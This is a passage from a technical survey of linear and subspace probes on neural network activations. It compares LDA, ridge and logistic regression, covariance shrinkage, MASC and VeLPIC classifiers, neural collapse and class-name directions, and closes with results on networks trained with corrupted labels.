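where y is the label. If the activations are centred, setting the gradient to zero gives

(Σ + ¼δδᵀ + λI) w = ½δ

The term ¼δδᵀ is the extra variance due to the gap between the class means. Multiplying it by w gives a multiple of δ, so it can move to the right-hand side:

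(Σ + λI) w = (½ − ¼ δ·w) δ

The bracket on the right is just a number. The direction of w is therefore

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

At λ = 0 this is LDA. As λ grows, λI swamps Σ and the direction approaches δ, the difference of means.

Lee and Wang note the link between least squares without a penalty and LDA in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, and *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) proves that the link also holds with a penalty. Unequal class sizes change the constant b and the length of w but not its direction. For more than two classes, *Hierarchical clustered multiclass discriminant analysis via cross-validation* (2021) shows that ridge regression still gives the LDA directions if the numbers that represent the classes are chosen suitably.

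In the truth and length example, the formula simplifies to w ∝ (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). For any direction w, with the boundary halfway between the means, the accuracy is

Φ( ½ w·δ / √(w·Σw) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The next table gives the accuracy on new data when the within-class correlation stays at 0.8, and when it changes to 0 or −0.8 after the probe is built.

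| λ | Direction | Angle from δ | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | (1, −0.80) | 39° | 95.2% | 78.3% | 72.1% |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 22° | 91.7% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 4° | 85.6% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| No limit (difference of means) | (1, 0) | 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

With a correlation of −0.8, length now moves activations along (1, −1). LDA subtracts most of the second number to cancel the effect of length, but the subtraction now increases that effect. The difference of means ignores the second number, so the change in correlation doesn't affect its accuracy. LDA is more accurate than the difference of means only if the correlation in the new data is above 0.4, and the λ = 1 probe is more accurate only if it is above 0.2.

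The example favours the difference of means because the class means do not change. If the means had changed instead, every probe in the table could have performed worse.

Increasing λ makes the probe's weights along the cluster's two axes more equal. The within-class variance is 1.8 along the wide axis, (1, 1), and 0.2 along the narrow axis, (1, −1), and δ has equal components along both. The weight on each axis is its component of δ divided by the sum of its variance and λ. LDA, which has λ = 0, gives the narrow axis 1.8/0.2 = 9 times the weight of the wide one. The ratio falls to 2.8/1.2, or about 2.3, at λ = 1 and to less than 1.2 at λ = 10.

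A formula and an optimiser can produce the same probe, so that choice doesn't distinguish these methods. Gradient descent on the ridge regression loss reaches the same weights as the formula. A trained probe can also reproduce the difference of means. Neuroscientists sometimes shuffle the values of each coordinate separately among the examples of a class, which keeps the means and variances but removes the correlations. Logistic regression on shuffled data from the example would give (1, 0), up to sampling error.

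The main choice in computing these probes is how far to correct for covariance. Logistic regression covers a similar range of directions as its ridge penalty shrinks toward zero, but on separable data it ends at the maximum-margin direction instead of the LDA direction.

### How many examples each method needs

The agreement between LDA and logistic regression holds for unlimited data. With a limited sample, both directions contain errors. Assuming the Gaussian model is correct, Efron (1975) compared the two methods' excess error, meaning the error rate above the lowest possible one, as the sample grows. Logistic regression was typically between half and two-thirds as efficient as LDA.

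Excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples, so an efficiency of one half means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples. Lee and Wang reproduce Efron's figures for different values of the separation, which is the distance between the class means after whitening:

| Separation | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 |
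| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 |

The truth and length example has a separation of 3.33, so logistic regression would need between 1.6 and 2.1 times as many examples as LDA. Examples near the boundary influence logistic regression most, and there are few of them when the classes are far apart, while LDA uses the position of every example.

Lee and Wang added other training losses to the comparison. At a separation of 3, the support vector machine, which is trained to leave a wide gap between the classes, had an efficiency of 0.541. A version with a squared loss reached 0.678, slightly better than logistic regression. They suggest this is partly because squared error leads to LDA.

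Efron's result depends on Gaussian data. Lakkapragada compared LDA and logistic regression on data from four other distributions, with 1,000 training examples each, and their accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points. Their predicted probabilities differed more. On exponentially distributed data, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 5.8 percentage points for LDA and 2.5 for logistic regression. This difference matters if someone reads a probe's output as a probability, but much less if they only use it to rank examples.

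Efron's result also assumes far more examples than dimensions. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), Ng and Jordan studied naive Bayes, a simpler method that works with fewer examples. It estimates the variance of each dimension but treats correlations within a class as zero. With Gaussian data and equal variances in the two classes, this is LDA with every off-diagonal entry of Σ set to zero.

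Ignoring correlations limits the probe's accuracy. In the truth and length example, both variances are 1, so naive Bayes gives the difference of means and can't exceed 84.1 percent, while logistic regression approaches 95.2 percent. But naive Bayes can get close to its limit with far fewer examples. Ng and Jordan showed that the number it needs can grow with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, while logistic regression can need a number proportional to the number of dimensions. Going from 100 dimensions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the number of dimensions by 100.

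The logarithmic result holds under certain conditions. In the simplest case, a fixed fraction of the dimensions carry information about the label and the correlations within each class are weak. Ng and Jordan also tested both methods on 15 datasets. Naive Bayes was usually better with few examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it with more. The exceptions were mostly small datasets, which may have had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up.

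They explained that Efron had found no such advantage for a method based on means and variances because his version of LDA estimates the full covariance matrix. This estimate is unreliable unless the number of examples grows at least as fast as the number of dimensions.

### When dimensions outnumber examples

Language-model probes often have too few examples to estimate an invertible covariance matrix. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Subtracting the class means from 500 examples in two classes leaves at most 498 linearly independent deviations. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 3,598 directions, and LDA would have to divide by it.

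Having more examples than dimensions prevents division by zero, but the estimated variances can still be far off. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as dimensions. The estimated variances along the principal directions will range from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to a standard result in random matrix theory. LDA should equal the difference of means, since the true variance is the same in every direction, but with the estimated matrix it scales some directions about 34 times as much as others.

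Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this amplifies noise. They studied probes that predict a number, such as the birth year of a person named in a prompt to Llama-2-7B. They used 8,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, which is close to the ratio above. Along each principal direction, a ridge probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

The penalty appears as λ/n because they add up the errors instead of averaging them.

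Even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_v σ_f/√n, where n is the number of examples, σ_v is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, and σ_f is that of the target. Without a penalty, dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v √n), which grows as σ_v shrinks.

With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.011, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets about 1.1. Setting λ/n to 1 reduces these weights to about 0.006 and 0.0001, so the narrow direction now has the smaller weight. Emneby and colleagues note that high variance alone doesn't give a direction a large weight under a very large penalty. The weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, so a wide direction unrelated to the target still gets almost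 no weight.

Shrinkage applies the same remedy to the covariance matrix. It replaces the estimate Σ̂ with a mixture

(1 − γ)Σ̂ + γτI

where τ is the average variance across dimensions and γ is between 0 and 1. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this gives the same direction as adding λI, with γ = λ/(λ + τ), and that the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed it in 1989 as regularised discriminant analysis. In the truth and length example τ is 1, so λ = 1 means mixing the two matrices equally.

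The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates γ from the training data by minimising the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used it in an LDA probe that distinguished human writing from a language model's, based on activations averaged over each text. The method needs no validation set, but, as Shen and Dong observe, it minimises error in the covariance matrix rather than in classification.

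Some software shrinks each class's covariance separately, but *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) pools the deviations from each class's mean into one estimate because separate shrinkage fails with two examples per class. Two examples deviate from their mean by equal and opposite amounts, so each gives the same estimate of the covariance. The Ledoit–Wolf formula measures uncertainty by how much such estimates differ, so it applies no shrinkage here, even though shrinkage is most needed with so few examples.

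A poor covariance estimate can also distort comparisons with more complex probes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites other 2026 work arguing that non-linear probes sometimes appear better only because the linear baseline used a poor estimate, and that LDA with shrinkage recovers much of the difference.

Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) before applying LDA. PCA finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and the researcher keeps only the top few. Ridge gradually reduces the weight on directions with little variance, while PCA sets the weight on the discarded directions to zero.

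Reducing dimensions with PCA can discard the most useful information, because PCA ignores the labels. In the truth and length example, the top component points along (1, 0.55), mostly because length varies so much. A probe restricted to that component reaches 75.0 percent accuracy, compared with 84.1 percent for the difference of means.

Shen and Dong instead limit the number of parameters in the inverse covariance matrix. Their method, LDA-GO, computes the class means directly from the data but trains the inverse matrix by gradient descent. It builds the matrix from at most 20 directions plus a multiple of the identity, so 4,096 dimensions require at most about 82,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million. Depending on the data, it minimises either a Gaussian loss or the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression. LDA-GO won 17 of their 20 simulated comparisons against methods that included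 LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and logistic regression.

### RAPTOR and the tuned ridge penalty

The most direct way to choose a penalty is to try several and keep the one that works best. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for logistic regression in *RAPTOR*. For each model, layer and concept, they standardised the activations, trained probes with different values of the penalty λ, and chose the value with the highest validation accuracy. They then retrained the probe on the training and validation sets together and converted its weights back to the original scale.

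Gao and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six datasets that included true and false statements, sarcastic headlines and hate speech. They chose the layer with the highest validation accuracy. Each figure below is an average over all 36 combinations of model and dataset and five random splits of the data.

| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer | Average over all layers |
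|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 74.7% |
| Logistic regression, fixed λ | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Logistic regression, tuned λ (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 81.9% |

At the best layer, most of the trained probe's advantage over the difference of means came from tuning. The trained probe was 0.9 percentage points ahead with a fixed penalty, and tuning added another 3.1. On one dataset of short claims, the difference of means beat the fixed-penalty probe for all six models, but the tuned probe beat both.

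The fixed penalty was a realistic choice for the comparison. Gao and colleagues set λ to 1 divided by the number of training examples, which is equivalent to the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* used the same setting for its logistic regression probes. The result of comparing a trained probe with a difference of means can therefore depend on whether anyone changed the default.

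Standardising may also account for part of the gap, because the difference-of-means probe used the raw activations. RAPTOR divides each number by its standard deviation before training and divides its weight by the same amount afterwards. With a very large λ, this gives weights proportional to δ_j/s_j², where s_j is the standard deviation of the j-th number, rather than the difference-of-means probe's δ_j. These weights correct for variances but not for correlations, much like naive Bayes, so RAPTOR's penalty mainly controls how far the probe corrects for correlations.

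Gao and colleagues also measured how much the direction depended on the particular examples. They refitted the probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data, and compared the directions. The median cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The difference of means was more stable than either, as expected of an average. These figures overstate stability across independent datasets, because any two runs shared about 80 percent of their examples.

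To explain the effect of λ, they analysed a simplified model in which activations are Gaussian and there is a single correct direction. A trained probe's weights then have a part of length α along the correct direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it, caused by noise. Two probes trained on separate data have a cosine similarity of about

α² / (α² + σ²)

If the two parts are equally long, the probes are 60 degrees apart, although each is only 45 degrees from the correct direction. The penalty changes the balance between α and σ, which changes both accuracy and stability.

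The model also predicts that accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of examples to dimensions, so 500 examples with 4,096 numbers each should give about the same accuracy as 1,000 examples with 8,192. Gao and colleagues tested the predictions by varying the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The median rank correlation between predicted and real accuracies was 0.86, though they had picked the best-fitting penalty for each comparison.

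Tuning λ only helps on data like the validation set. In the truth and length example, a large validation set with a correlation of 0.8 would lead to choosing λ = 0, which gives an accuracy of 95.2 percent. If the correlation then changed to −0.8, that choice would give the lowest accuracy in the table, 72.1 percent.

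## Probes that give each class a vector or a subspace

Nearest-class-mean and LDA probes compare an activation with the class means, which are points. Other probes represent each class by a vector from the origin, or by a subspace such as a line or plane through the origin, and pick the class whose vector or subspace makes the smallest angle with the activation. The vector or subspace can come from labelled activations, the network's output weights, or the activation for the class name.

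### MASC, step by step

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, built the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC) to probe networks trained on partly wrong labels. It works on one layer at a time:

1. For every training activation, add its negative to the same class. For example, (3, 4) brings (−3, −4) with it.
2. Run PCA on each class separately.
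3. Keep the top components until they explain 99 percent of the class's variance. These directions span the class subspace.
4. Project the new activation onto each class subspace, which means finding the closest point in it.
5. Measure the angle between the activation and each projection, and choose the class with the smallest angle.

PCA normally measures variation around the average of the data. Adding the negative of each data point makes that average zero, so each subspace passes through the origin, the point from which the angles are measured.

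The eight statements from the earlier worked example show how much the 99 percent threshold matters. The four false statements have activations (0, 1), (1, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). With their negatives added, the variance is 12.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). The top component explains 96.2 percent of the total, which is below the threshold, so MASC keeps both components, and together they span the plane. MASC also keeps both components for the true statements. Every activation lies in both subspaces, at an angle of zero to each, so MASC can't classify any of them.

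If MASC instead keeps one component per class, each subspace is a line. The line for false statements rises at 45 degrees and the line for true statements at 17.7 degrees. The activation (8, 4) points at 26.6 degrees, which is 18.4 degrees from the false line and 8.9 degrees from the true line, so MASC correctly classifies it as true.

The same problem can arise in many dimensions. Suppose a class's activations have 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction around a mean of length 5. Reaching 99 percent takes 990 components, so the subspace leaves out only 10 directions, and which 10 is due to chance. MASC is better suited to classes that vary mainly in a small fraction of the directions.

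MASC needed less computation than LDA on every network that Ketha and Ramaswamy tested, but more than logistic regression or the nearest-class-mean probe.

### Why MASC is quadratic

MASC has no loss and no hidden layers, so it looks like a linear probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, proved that it isn't one. Let p₁, …, p_k be the components of one class, each of length 1 and all at right angles. The projection of an activation x onto the class subspace is

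x_c = (x·p₁)p₁ + … + (x·p_k)p_k

The line from x_c to x meets the subspace at a right angle, so the origin, x_c and x form a right-angled triangle. The cosine of the angle θ at the origin is |x_c| / |x|, and by Pythagoras

cos²θ = [(x·p₁)² + … + (x·p_k)²] / |x|²

The denominator is the same for every class, so choosing the smallest angle is the same as choosing the largest sum of squared projections. That sum contains squares and products of the numbers in x, which makes MASC a quadratic classifier.

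Squaring removes the sign, so x and −x always get the same label. Suppose one class clusters around (3, 0) and another, its mirror image, around (−3, 0). After MASC adds the negative of each point, the two classes have identical data and subspaces. A difference-of-means probe would separate them easily.

In other cases the squares help. They let MASC solve the earlier problem that no linear classifier can solve, where an activation holds two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they match. The "yes" activations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), lie on one line, and the "no" activations lie on a perpendicular line. The difference between the two squared projections is 2x₁x₂, so MASC in effect multiplies the two numbers. High MASC accuracy therefore doesn't show that a property is linearly decodable.

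The mirror symmetry doesn't matter in a layer that ends with a ReLU, because its activations are never negative, so x and −x can't both occur unless x is zero. It can matter in a transformer's residual stream, where both can occur.

### VeLPIC and the sign of a component

Ketha and Ramaswamy wanted to know how much of what MASC recovered was linearly decodable, so they designed a linear counterpart, the Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier (VeLPIC). It adds the negatives and runs PCA on each class as before, but keeps only the top component. This unit vector, after a possible change of sign, is the class vector v_c. VeLPIC picks the class with the largest score:

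score_c = v_c·x

This is a linear classifier with every constant set to zero.

PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so the class vector could point the wrong way, which would give members of the class large negative scores. To set the sign, VeLPIC projects the original activations, without the added negatives, onto the component and flips the vector if the average projection is negative.

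With the sign fixed, VeLPIC can separate the mirror-image clusters that MASC cannot, since their class vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). On the matching-numbers problem, it classifies only two of the four combinations correctly. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the sign rule cannot determine a sign, and either choice mislabels half of each class.

After a ReLU, VeLPIC and a one-component MASC always agree. The activations have no negative entries, so each class's top component can be chosen to have none either. Every projection is then zero or positive, and squaring the projections doesn't change which is largest. Any difference between VeLPIC and a MASC with more components therefore comes from the extra components.

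### When a class vector follows the class mean

It is tempting to think of a class vector as the class mean scaled to length 1. Whether that is right depends on how the class is spread out. Adding the negatives makes PCA work on the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ, which is

Σ + μμᵀ

where μ is the class mean and Σ is the covariance of that class. Along a unit vector v, this gives a variance of

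v·Σv + (v·μ)²

The first term measures scatter around the mean, and the second measures how far the mean lies from the origin in that direction. The top component maximises their sum, so either term can determine its direction.

Take a class whose two numbers vary independently, with variances 0.25 and 4:

| Class mean | Variance along (1, 0) | Variance along (0, 1) | Class vector |
|---|---|---|---|
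| (3, 0) | 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 | 4 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 4 | (0, 1) |

In the first row, the class vector points along the mean. In the second, it is at right angles to the mean, and its sign is arbitrary because the mean's projection onto it is zero. The class vector switches between these directions when the mean is about 1.94 from the origin. If another class has the mean (−1, 0) and the same covariance as the class in the second row, its class vector lies on the same line, so the two vectors can't be used to tell the classes apart. A nearest-class-mean probe would separate them with 97.7 percent accuracy.

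The squared length of the mean has to exceed the variance in a single direction, not the total. In the 1,000-number example, the total scatter is 1,000 and the squared length of the mean is 25. The class vector still follows the mean, because the variance along the mean is 26, compared with 1 in every other direction. MASC would need 990 components for the same class.

Even when every class vector points in the direction of its class mean, VeLPIC differs from the nearest-class-mean probe. That probe's weights and constants depend on the length of the mean, while VeLPIC scales every vector to length 1 and has no constants. Two classes with means (2, 0) and (6, 0) and little scatter therefore have the same class vector, (1, 0), although they are easy to tell apart by distance. Multiplying an activation by any positive number also doesn't change VeLPIC's choice.

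The eight statements show a milder version of this. The class vectors are (0.71, 0.71) for false and (0.95, 0.30) for true. VeLPIC classifies seven statements correctly but labels the false statement at (1, 0) true, because its score for true is 0.95 and its score for false is 0.71. Its boundary has to pass through the origin, and the line through the origin with this slope doesn't separate the classes. The difference between the two class vectors points 59 degrees away from the difference of means.

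### The same rule in the 1960s

MASC uses the same decision rule as CLAFIC (class-featuring information compression), which Satosi Watanabe developed in work that Fukui's *Subspace Methods* (2020) dates to 1967. Iijima independently developed a similar method. Japanese companies used extended versions to recognise handwritten Chinese characters.

Fukui describes the method as running PCA on each class's uncentred data and choosing the class with the largest cos²θ. This is MASC with image patterns in place of activations. Haralick, in *Subspace Classifiers*, also chooses the number of components by their share of the total variance and proves that the largest sum of squared projections gives the smallest angle. Haralick's version differs only in subtracting the mean of all the training data before finding the components, so that a large mean shared by every class no longer dominates the subspaces.

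Fukui reports that the original method often wasn't accurate enough in practice, because it fits each class's subspace without using data from the other classes. A direction that explains much of the variation in one class can explain just as much in another. VeLPIC has the same weakness. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that ignoring the boundary between classes could help when many labels are wrong.

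Later researchers corrected for the overlap in several ways. Watanabe removed from each subspace the part it shared with the others. Learning subspace methods start with subspaces computed from class geometry and then train them. They classify each training example and, after every mistake, rotate the wrong class's subspace slightly away from the example and the correct class's subspace slightly towards it. They repeat this until the errors reach a minimum.

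Haralick also describes a variant by Jorma Laaksonen and Erkki Oja that runs PCA around each class mean. To classify x, it subtracts each class's mean from x, removes the part of the difference that lies in that class's subspace, and assigns x to the class for which the remaining vector is shortest.

This variant treats a class's top component as noise, whereas VeLPIC uses it to detect the class. In the example with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the top component is still (0, 1), but the classifier now discards movement along it and compares only the first number with the two means, which gives the full 97.7 percent accuracy.

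### Reading activations with the network's output weights

A trained classifier already contains one vector per class, in the weights of its output layer. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, used these vectors to read earlier layers. Besides an activation for each patch of the image, a vision transformer keeps one for an extra class token. At the end, it multiplies the class token's activation by a matrix with one row, or class embedding, for each class. Vilas and colleagues multiplied the activations of other tokens and layers by the same matrix:

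score_c = e_c·x

where e_c is the embedding for class c. This needs no new training and no labelled examples, because the network learned the weights when it learned its task. The idea came from language models, where researchers had projected activations onto the output vectors for words.

In the last layer of ViT-B/32, a standard vision transformer, the correct class had the highest score for 60.7 percent of the image patches, even though the networks studied mostly apply the matrix only to the final class token. Across seven versions of the network, the figure ranged from 52 to 90 percent. The correct class also tended to rank higher in later layers.

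The result depended on attention between patches. When Vilas and colleagues blocked it, the 60.7 percent fell to 0.12 percent. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token made no difference. The correct class also came first for 56.2 percent of the patches that showed only background, and still did for 38.7 percent after the researchers removed every patch showing the object. So the class embeddings partly encode the surroundings in which a class usually appears.

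Vilas and colleagues compared their method with linear probes, training a separate probe for each layer and token position on ten examples per class. The trained probes were generally more accurate in some of the inner layers. This makes sense because a trained probe can use whatever directions separate the classes at its own layer, while the class embeddings fit the last layer. A low class-embedding score in an early layer may only mean that the network encodes the class differently there.

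Vilas and colleagues then removed patches in order of each patch's probe score and measured the network's accuracy. The trained probes' scores did not reliably predict which patches mattered to the network's decision, whereas rankings from their own method did. The comparison was not entirely fair to the trained probes, because for their own method they ranked patches by a gradient, which estimates how much extra attention to a patch would help the correct class, instead of by the simple projection score.

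### Neural collapse

Output weights and class means come from different calculations, but in the last layer of a well-trained classifier they tend to line up. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this by training image classifiers long after they had stopped making mistakes on the training set. They tested three types of network on seven datasets, with the same number of examples in every class, and observed four trends that they named neural collapse:

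- Activations in the last layer move towards their class mean, so the within-class covariance shrinks towards zero.
- The class means, after subtracting the mean of all the data, become equally long and spread as far apart in angle as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.11 for ten.
- The output weights for each class point along its centred class mean.
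- The network's decisions approach those of a nearest-class-mean probe.

The alignment of weights and means follows from the training loss. Suppose training with a ridge penalty has reached a point where the gradient is zero. With cross-entropy loss, the output weights for class c then satisfy

w_c ∝ average of (y_c − p_c)h

where h is an example's last-layer activation, y_c is 1 if the example belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, and p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Each example pulls the weights of its own class towards its activation and pushes the other classes' weights away. If every activation equals its class mean, and the remaining errors are equal in size and evenly shared among the wrong classes, the average simplifies to

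w_c ∝ μ_c − μ_G

where μ_G is the mean of all the data.

In a collapsed layer, a class has no scatter, so its second-moment matrix is μμᵀ and its VeLPIC vector is the class mean scaled to length 1. The output weights point along the centred mean, but VeLPIC doesn't centre, so the two can differ. For example, if two collapsed classes have means (6, 0) and (4, 0), their centred means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their output weights point in opposite directions. Both VeLPIC vectors are (1, 0), so VeLPIC can't separate the classes. If the means were (1, 5) and (−1, 5) instead, it would separate them perfectly.

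Real networks only approach this limit. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training rarely reaches it, because the loss can keep falling as the scores grow, without the angles improving. They proposed two losses that fix every activation and every class weight vector at length 1, which prevents this. Networks trained with these losses came within about 5 percent of full collapse on the standard measures. Their argument is compatible with Papyan and colleagues' finding that networks move towards collapse as training continues.

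Koromilas and colleagues also replaced a trained probe with class means, using supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to bring activations from the same class together and push different classes apart. Researchers usually discard the last part of that network and train a linear probe on an earlier layer. Koromilas and colleagues kept the last part and used the class means there as the classifier. This gave about the same accuracy without hours of probe training. Because the two classifiers use activations from different layers, the result doesn't show that class means would match a trained probe on the same activations.

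Neural collapse is weaker support for class vectors on new examples and in middle layers. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an image network whose training activations collapsed did not show the same collapse on test images. This matters because probes have to classify new examples. *From Coefficients to Directions* (2025) cites evidence that a similar structure emerges gradually with depth in middle layers, where researchers often place probes.

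Language models can't form the full structure over their vocabularies, because spreading C class means evenly takes at least C − 1 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 128,000 possible tokens but only 4,096 dimensions. This limit doesn't affect a probe for a property with two or three values, but the model wasn't trained with those values as its output classes, so their representations aren't guaranteed to collapse.

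### Using the name of a class

A language model offers another source of class directions, because it can read the name of the class. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, ran names such as "France" through a model and saved the activations. They subtracted the average activation of all the class names and scaled each result to length 1:

d_k = (h_k − h̄) / |h_k − h̄|

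where h_k is the activation for the name of class k and h̄ is the average over the names. They then classified phrases that described a class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", by projecting their activations, also centred on h̄, onto each direction. Centring removes what the names share, such as being countries. It also means that a direction depends on the other classes in the list. The activation for "Apple" gives one direction when compared with other fruits and another when compared with other companies.

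Each transformer layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and Saurez and colleagues probed each head's output separately. The table gives accuracy for the best head in LLaMA3-8B. The last column shows how often the model itself gave the highest probability to the text of the correct class name.

| Task | Classes | Class-name directions | With a trained transformation | Model's text output |
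|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6 | 84.2% | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Countries | 5 | 83.0% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| Cartoon characters | 6 | 54.5% | 61.3% | 42.0% |
| Authors | 6 | 63.0% | 75.1% | 68.8% |
| Languages | 6 | 89.1% | 87.8% | 94.0% |
| Emotions | 6 | 52.4% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| Fruits | 4 | 59.4% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| Companies | 4 | 80.3% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The class-name probe scores well above chance on every task without any labelled phrases. Training a transformation on the class names alone, to push their activations further apart, improves accuracy on six of the eight tasks (fourth column).

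These figures still make the method look somewhat better than it is. LLaMA3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and finding the best one requires labelled phrases. Choosing the head with the highest accuracy can also inflate the result if the same phrases are used to choose the head and test it. The method worked much less well in GPT-2 Small, an older and far smaller model, where the best head reached 25.4 percent accuracy on animals, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing.

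Saurez and colleagues attribute the method's success to the transformer's architecture. The output layer applies the same weights in every context, so it can use a feature only if the feature affects the activation in a consistent way along those weights. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic with a small neural network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In some other runs, the activations happened to form a circle, and the linear probe also worked. A linear output layer therefore seems to encourage linearly decodable features.

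In their measurements on four tasks, the class name had a higher average cosine similarity with phrases from its own class than with phrases from other classes in between 86 and 98 percent of LLaMA3-8B's attention heads. Their claim that the activation for a name is proportional to the direction of its class is too strong for this evidence. By their own account, an activation also contains other features, and they subtract the average of the names because the names share some of them.

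### Class Vectors that record a change

In *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, Kim and Do (2025) use the term "Class Vector" for something else. They compare an image classifier before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a network to a new task. The Class Vector is

κ_c = (class mean after fine-tuning) − (class mean before fine-tuning)

The Class Vector records how far and in which direction the class's mean moved during fine-tuning. If the mean was (3, 0) before fine-tuning and (3, 1) afterwards, the Class Vector is (0, 1), although the class still lies mostly along (1, 0). Projecting an activation onto (0, 1) would therefore be a poor way to recognise the class.

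Kim and Do use these vectors to edit a network. To make a classifier forget a class, for instance, they reverse the movement that fine-tuning caused. They can add the edit to the activations while the network runs, or retrain a few layers to produce the shifted activations. On MNIST, forgetting one digit reduced accuracy on it from 99.9 percent to zero, while accuracy on the other digits stayed at 99.7 percent.

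## A comparison on networks trained with wrong labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy built MASC to study networks that had learned wrong labels. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown that an image network can fit randomly assigned training labels. Researchers call this memorisation because the network reproduces nearly every training label, right or wrong, but does badly on new images.

The poor accuracy on new images might arise because training on wrong labels destroys the information about the true classes in every layer, or because some layers keep that information but the network's output doesn't reflect it. A probe can help distinguish these explanations. Ketha and Ramaswamy call a probe's accuracy on true test labels "latent generalization" to distinguish it from the network's own test accuracy.

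### Eight networks and their corrupted labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy's first paper covers eight combinations of network and dataset. The simplest networks are MLPs with four fully connected hidden layers. The others are small convolutional networks (CNNs), the older and much larger AlexNet, and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

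The label corruption degree p is the probability of replacing a training label with one drawn at random from all the classes. The draw sometimes returns the original label, so with K classes the expected share of changed labels is p − p/K. For ten classes, 80 percent corruption changes 72 percent of the labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy used corruption degrees from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20.

Each network trained until it fitted at least 99 percent of its training labels, or for 500 epochs if it never did. Training did not include dropout, early stopping or other methods that discourage memorisation, so some networks did poorly even with clean labels.

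They then built a MASC probe for several layers of each network, using the same training images and corrupted labels, so the probe had no more information about the true labels than the network had. The test images kept their true labels.

### How much the probes recovered

The MLP trained on MNIST with 80 percent label corruption classified about a third of the test images correctly, while MASC applied to the network's best layer classified over 80 percent correctly. For the CNN on Fashion-MNIST, the figures were about 25 and 75 percent. The table gives test accuracy for all eight combinations, averaged over three training runs. The last column is for MASC probes built from the true training labels.

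| Network and dataset | Network, clean labels | Network, 80% corruption | MASC, corrupted labels | MASC, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 97.9% | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| CNN, MNIST | 99.2% | 28.3% | 85.2% | 96.1% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 19.7% | 32.4% | 48.4% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 18.3% | 29.3% | 43.7% |
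| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 15.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

Ketha and Ramaswamy's text gives 34 percent for the first network at 80 percent corruption, but their averages give 32.1.

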